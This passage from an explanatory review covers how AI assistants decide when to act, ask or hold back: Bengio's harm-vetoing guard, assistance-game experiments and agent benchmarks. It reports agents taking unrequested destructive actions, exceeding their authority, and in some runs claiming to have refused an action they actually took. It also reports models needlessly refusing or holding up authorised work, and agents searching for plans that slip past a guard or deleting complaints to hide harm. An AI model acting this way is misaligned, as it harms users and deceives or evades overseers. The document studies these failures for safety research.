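Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring whether events still match the world model, and having a trusted backup system take over if they don't. Approving the assistant for one day at a time would make verification easier, because the verifier would have to consider only what the assistant could do that day.

### Defining harm

A veto needs a definition of harm, which may be as hard to write as a complete objective. Bengio proposes that people describe harm in ordinary language and that the predictor consider every plausible interpretation. If one reading of "financial harm" includes losing a deposit and another doesn't, the first reading can trigger the veto. Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition able to withstand an AI searching for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They argue that their definition needn't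 be perfect, because it affects only the guard and the analysis, and the predictor isn't trained to pursue it.

This reply is weaker when the agent proposing the actions is highly capable. An agent that searches thousands of plans for one that passes may find one the guard misjudges. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem in their 2024 paper. They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm, for example by deleting the user's complaints. A cautious enough guard probably keeps both the hypothesis that harm is what happens to the user and the hypothesis that harm is what she reports, as in Cohen and Hutter's argument about an agent seizing its own reward. The guard can then block the first attempt at tampering if the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

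### Missing hypotheses and costly searches

The bounds can fail if the true hypothesis isn't among those the predictor considers. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and a predictor that considers only two hypotheses, say that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the predictor assigns a 99.98% probability to the coin favouring heads. With more flips, it will assign an equally high probability to the coin favouring tails, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

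Bengio's main reply is that the list should contain every possible program, so it would include any explanation a person could think of. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and Bengio considers a missing hypothesis the most dangerous error it could make. The network gives such a hypothesis almost no probability, so sampling from the network won't reveal that it is missing. Bengio proposes searching more widely and making sure that the network covers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too. But the literature is unlikely to include facts about a particular user, such as a change of job, so the network could still miss hypotheses that depend on them.

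The search also takes a lot of computation. Exact calculation is infeasible, and Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. A quick search may miss a dangerous hypothesis. Bengio proposes training large networks to search well and computing for longer when a decision is difficult, so that the estimate improves with the computing power available. Ideally, a network would produce a proof that no plausible hypothesis predicts too much harm.

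*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, and that if the guard is as capable as the untrusted AI, there may be no reason to use the untrusted AI at all. Bengio and colleagues favor a guard because they think judging one proposed action is more likely to be feasible than verifying a system for every possible input. LawZero's design also keeps a separate generator to come up with ideas, which the neutral predictor then checks.

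### When the veto blocks too much

Some simple hypotheses fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions will do harm. Bengio and colleagues don't yet have an upper limit on how much useful work the guard would block because of these hypotheses. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe actions so that the guard can learn to allow them.

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. The 2026 theory assumes that withholding an answer is safe, but for agents it requires a cautious default action instead. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a guardrail that can choose a safe action itself if the agent can still reach safety. For example, if an airline cancels a user's flight overnight, the guardrail might hold a refundable seat until she wakes up.

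A veto also can't make an agent do something it hasn't proposed. If an assistant never cancels a room that the user no longer needs, each of its actions may pass the check, but she still has to pay for the room. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* therefore uses guard models to look for unfulfilled obligations.

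## What have tests of working systems shown?

For a long time, researchers studied assistance games only in toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. More recently, they have built assistants based on this theory that can handle far more goals, and have tested one with real people. Most tests of AI agents, however, measure how often ordinary language models, which lack this design, hold back when they should.

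### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues created an assistance game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A player sees the plan of a house and builds it from blocks, while an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

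PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed at this task. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero, the researchers' own algorithm, separates working out the goal from deciding how to act. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the player will do next, how many points are still to come and which moves look promising. The algorithm then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does, and averages the points for each move over the predicted houses. The assistant can dig a foundation early because that takes little knowledge of the plan, but it has to leave decorations until it knows more.

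Training also requires a simulated player. To build one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and combined imitation of these people with planning. They also tried simulated players that collected as many points as possible. These finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and the assistants trained with them did worst. This supports the theoretical warning that an assistant's choices depend on how accurately it models the user.

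The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training was modelled on that of language models. One learned to predict what players do, and the other had the same training and then learned to imitate a human expert assistant. The table shows the results with the best simulated player.

| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
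| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four ways in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player removed one extra block, it removed the rest.

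The experiment shows that an AI can plan usefully while considering a huge number of possible goals and treating its user's actions as evidence about them. It provides little evidence about deference, because the assistant couldn't ask questions and the game had no off switch. Mistakes also did little harm, since either player could remove a misplaced block. They would do much more harm if a travel assistant bought non-refundable tickets and waited for corrections.

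### An agent that had learned the wrong goal

An older experiment did let the agent ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right, because it had learned a goal that matched the real one only in training.

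The researchers then let the agent hand over individual moves to an expert, a second agent trained on the new levels. They tried seven rules for when to hand over a move, each on 1,000 levels. Under five of the rules, the agent did so when it was unsure of its next move. Under the other two, it did so when a separate detector flagged the scene as unusual, based on either the image on the screen or the agent's internal representation of it.

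All seven rules for when to ask for help led to better results than no help. Under the five rules that had the agent ask when it was unsure of its move, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random worked better than those five rules and about as well as the two based on unusual scenes, probably because the agent got help earlier in the level when it asked at random.

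Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin, because running right had been enough to get the reward. To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained a controller on the new levels. It asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent, and it scored higher than the expert. So a good rule for when to ask for help exists, but the researchers could find it only by training on the situations that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

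This is a problem for confidence thresholds, because an agent can be sure of its next move while pursuing the wrong goal. An assistant that has learned from business trips to minimise travel time may be very confident about booking a 6 a.m. flight for a family with a baby. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues needs accurate distances between situations, and this result shows why that matters. But the algorithm also asks at random, and random questions did well here. The agent was small and knew only one game, so a language model might well notice the equivalent of a misplaced coin.

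### When agents should hold back

Language models detect many more kinds of problem, but they don't always stop when they detect one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead with one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

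The benchmark has eight kinds of scenario. The table illustrates each with the travel assistant and gives the average score of the 17 models.

| Reason to hold back | Example for a travel assistant | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The user asks for a flight but gives no date | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out my hotel" could mean changing it or cancelling it | 39% |
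| Conflicting requirements | The user wants to leave after 2 p.m. and arrive by noon the same day | 33% |
| High stakes | A one-line message asks the assistant to transfer all the user's savings | 36% |
| Missing tool | The hotel takes bookings only by telephone, and the assistant can't make calls | 67% |
| Tool failure | The system for checking a payment returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The invitation and the cousin's email give different dates | 28% |
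| Risk found along the way | Cancelling the hotel would also cancel the flight | 55% |

On average, the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. Some of their failures in the first group were due to incompetence, so they needlessly refused at most about 19% of those tasks.

The agents took the harmful action in about 22% of runs where they should have held back. That 22% includes the 2.6% of runs in which an agent took the action and then told the user that it had refused. In another 18% of runs, the agents avoided the harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong.

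Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results in the test, each handling about 59% of the pairs correctly, but their errors differed. Gemini succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks it should have done but held back in only 65.4% of those it should not have done. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

According to the theory of confidence thresholds, an agent should need more confidence before taking an action that could do more harm. Liu and colleagues found little sign of this in the models they tested. Among tasks where the models should have held back, they refused 63% of those that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of those that only required a report. The comparison is rough, because a wrong report can also do harm.

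The agents often had the information they needed. In scenarios where the problem appeared during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold that much.

Each model attempted each task only once. Language models wrote the tasks, and GPT-5.4, one of the 17 models tested, judged the replies. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

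### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten somewhat newer models. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students answered the same questions, and the table compares six of the models with the students' majority answers.

| Model | Acted when the students would have held back | Held back when the students would have acted |
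|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The students often disagreed with one another, so these figures only roughly measure how often a model was wrong. The figures also depend on how the researcher presents the choice. How often one model acted varied by as much as 52.5 percentage points between equivalent presentations.

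Some scenarios come in pairs meant to differ in one feature. For example, in one version the assistant would move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it would delete the file permanently. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. These results are closer to the theory's recommendations than those of AgentAbstain, although about half of these pairs also differed in some other way.

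Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as real tasks, with simulated tools and the option of asking the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The tasks didn't show a proposed action or mention permission, among other differences, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. But it suggests that a travel assistant might recommend checking with the user before buying a ticket, and then buy one without checking.

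The models did much better with written rules. Three of them applied explicit policies with 97% to 100% accuracy, and their few mistakes were unnecessary questions. The difficulty is mainly in cases where the user hasn't said what needs permission, which assistance games are meant to handle.

Other tests found both excessive caution and overreach. Models in *SteerBench-Work* (2026) were told to ask only before materially risky steps, such as destructive or costly ones, but Pochampally reports that they held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. In AuthorizationBench, which Pochampally also describes, agents carried out tasks based on 44 real cases of AI overreach. They exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first.

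### Learning to ask useful questions

Until recently, most language models rarely asked for clarification. The models tested in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored an average of 24.2% for asking clarifying questions, and 12 older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied assistance games directly to language models. Their method, REVOIR, requires no extra training. For a travel assistant it would work roughly as follows:

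1. A language model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each one fits the conversation.
2. It proposes some questions and imagines how the user would answer each one under each hypothesis.
3. It estimates how good the best action would be after each answer, and subtracts the cost of asking.
4. It asks the best question if this is worth more than acting now. Otherwise it acts.

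In one test, assistants cooked for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With a few example users in its instructions, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A rival model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without the example users, it only matched that assistant, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

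In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, the user could sometimes correct a wrong answer afterwards. This made asking first less useful, because mistakes were easy to fix. REVOIR asked fewer questions in this version and needed fewer clarifications overall, even counting the corrections, while the other methods needed more. Similarly, a travel assistant could draft an itinerary without asking first and let the user correct it, but ask before buying the tickets.

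By contrast, ordinary reasoning models given more time to think generally asked fewer questions, and their answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to try to improve their answers without considering whether to ask.

Two weaknesses of REVOIR are that it looks only one question ahead and that it relies on a language model to estimate what the user wants and how good each action would be. Language models also played the users in its tests. People took part in the tests of *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), in which training an assistant to ask better questions brought its results closer to the target. Better questions don't necessarily require more computation, since the training also reduced the assistant's average output, including its private reasoning, from 5,563 tokens per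 round to 2,698.

### Clarification without permission

An assistant can ask good questions about what its user wants and still never ask for permission. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined this difference in recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They adapted a popular test of tool use. In the original, the simulated user never answers questions, so a model that stops to ask before deleting a file or making a payment fails that part of the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the resulting incentive "compliance bias" and say measures of commercial success, such as the share of tasks an agent completes, reinforce it.

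Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who answers questions. They also classified 24 of the 128 available functions as destructive because they delete data, move money, contact other people or act on the physical world. With the simulated user answering, Haiku's success rate rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. Most of the gain came from the 101 conversations in which the user answered a question. Haiku completed 29 of these, compared with 11 of the same conversations when nobody answered.

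Almost all the useful questions were requests for clarification. Haiku had the user's separate approval for only 3.8% of its destructive actions, and Sonnet, which the researchers tested on a quarter of the conversations, had it for 1.2%. Users had explicitly requested most of these actions, so going ahead wasn't necessarily rash. An assistant just told to "cancel my room at the Lisbon hotel" may not need to ask again.

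Destructive actions that nobody requested are better evidence of rashness. In 200 ordinary conversations where the user could not answer questions, Sonnet took 17 such actions and Haiku took 24. Over all 800 conversations, Haiku took 201, and it took the same number when the user could answer. Clarifying questions helped Haiku complete its tasks but did not make it more restrained.

The models sometimes did more damage when they lacked the right tool. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model designed for tool use, took 48 unrequested destructive actions in the ordinary conversations and 104 in a version that temporarily withheld a function it needed. A travel assistant that can't change a booking might cancel it instead.

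### Fitting confirmations to the user

Users differ in how often they want an assistant to check with them. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn this from earlier conversations. They defined 31 preferences about how an agent should behave, including how often it should ask for confirmation, and had a language model play users who hinted at a preference without stating it.

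Four models worked with either generic instructions or a record of an earlier conversation and instructions to infer the user's preferences from it. With the record, the average score for matching the user's preferences rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, an improvement of 18.5%. Scores for the user's overall experience, including how tiring and efficient the conversation was, rose by 7.6%. Language models gave the scores, but their ratings agreed moderately to strongly with those of five volunteers on a small sample.

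This is some evidence that an assistant can adapt its habits to its user. However, Li and colleagues did not measure whether the agents asked before the actions that mattered most. Someone who finds confirmations annoying when booking refundable rooms may still want one before transferring savings, and an assistant that learned only a general dislike of questions could skip the confirmation in both cases.

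An and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but they propose that an assistant should choose what to ask based on why it is unsure. If it has mostly relied on other people's habits, it could ask about the user's general preference. If it knows her preference but not her situation, it could ask about the situation. They suggest judging such assistants by how accurately they predict, but also by how often and when they interrupt, how much harm their mistakes cause and how easily users can correct them.

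### Rules outside the model

Some deployed products don't leave the decision to ask to the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, for example, requires the user to approve every purchase. Such a requirement can protect the user, but it is no evidence that the model would have asked on its own. The low rates of asking in DelegationBench and CAREFUL-Bench come from models without such a requirement, so a product that added one to the same models could be much safer than those results suggest.

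A rule has to be binding to have this effect. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. When Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the tool descriptions for eight models, they found no measurable change in the models' behaviour. They did not test the labels together with instructions to use them. The models' success with written policies in DelegationBench suggests such instructions could help.

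Software can also check each proposed action before carrying it out. In 144 scenarios with seven families of models, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their checks for missing information, unconfirmed facts and missing approval. The checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while the agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where they had authorisation. Requiring the user to approve every payment would let no payment through without approval, but it relies on her to read what she approves.

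### Rare and irreversible harm

None of these experiments tests a guarantee against rare, irreversible harm. AssistanceZero and REVOIR only approximate the best policy in an assistance game, and neither has a proven limit on the harm it might do. The other tests of language models mostly measured how ordinary models behave, so those models' failures don't refute the theorems about specially designed agents.

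The tests are also too small to establish very low error rates. A model that held back correctly in all 263 relevant AgentAbstain tasks could still have a true failure rate of up to 1.1%, by the earlier calculation for error-free trials. That rate would be low enough for an assistant to act alone when a mistake is 50 times as bad as asking a question, but not when it is 1,000 times as bad. Repeating the same scenario five times, as Pochampally did, helps show how consistent a model is but reveals little about situations outside the test.

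The scores also do not measure how often an assistant would cause harm in daily use. Liu and colleagues designed half of their tasks so that the agent should hold back, whereas most requests to a travel assistant are probably harmless. The rate of wrongful action per request could therefore be far below 22%. However, a user who makes thousands of requests may eventually make one unlike any in a benchmark, and a test with a simulated bank account cannot show whether she could get her money back.
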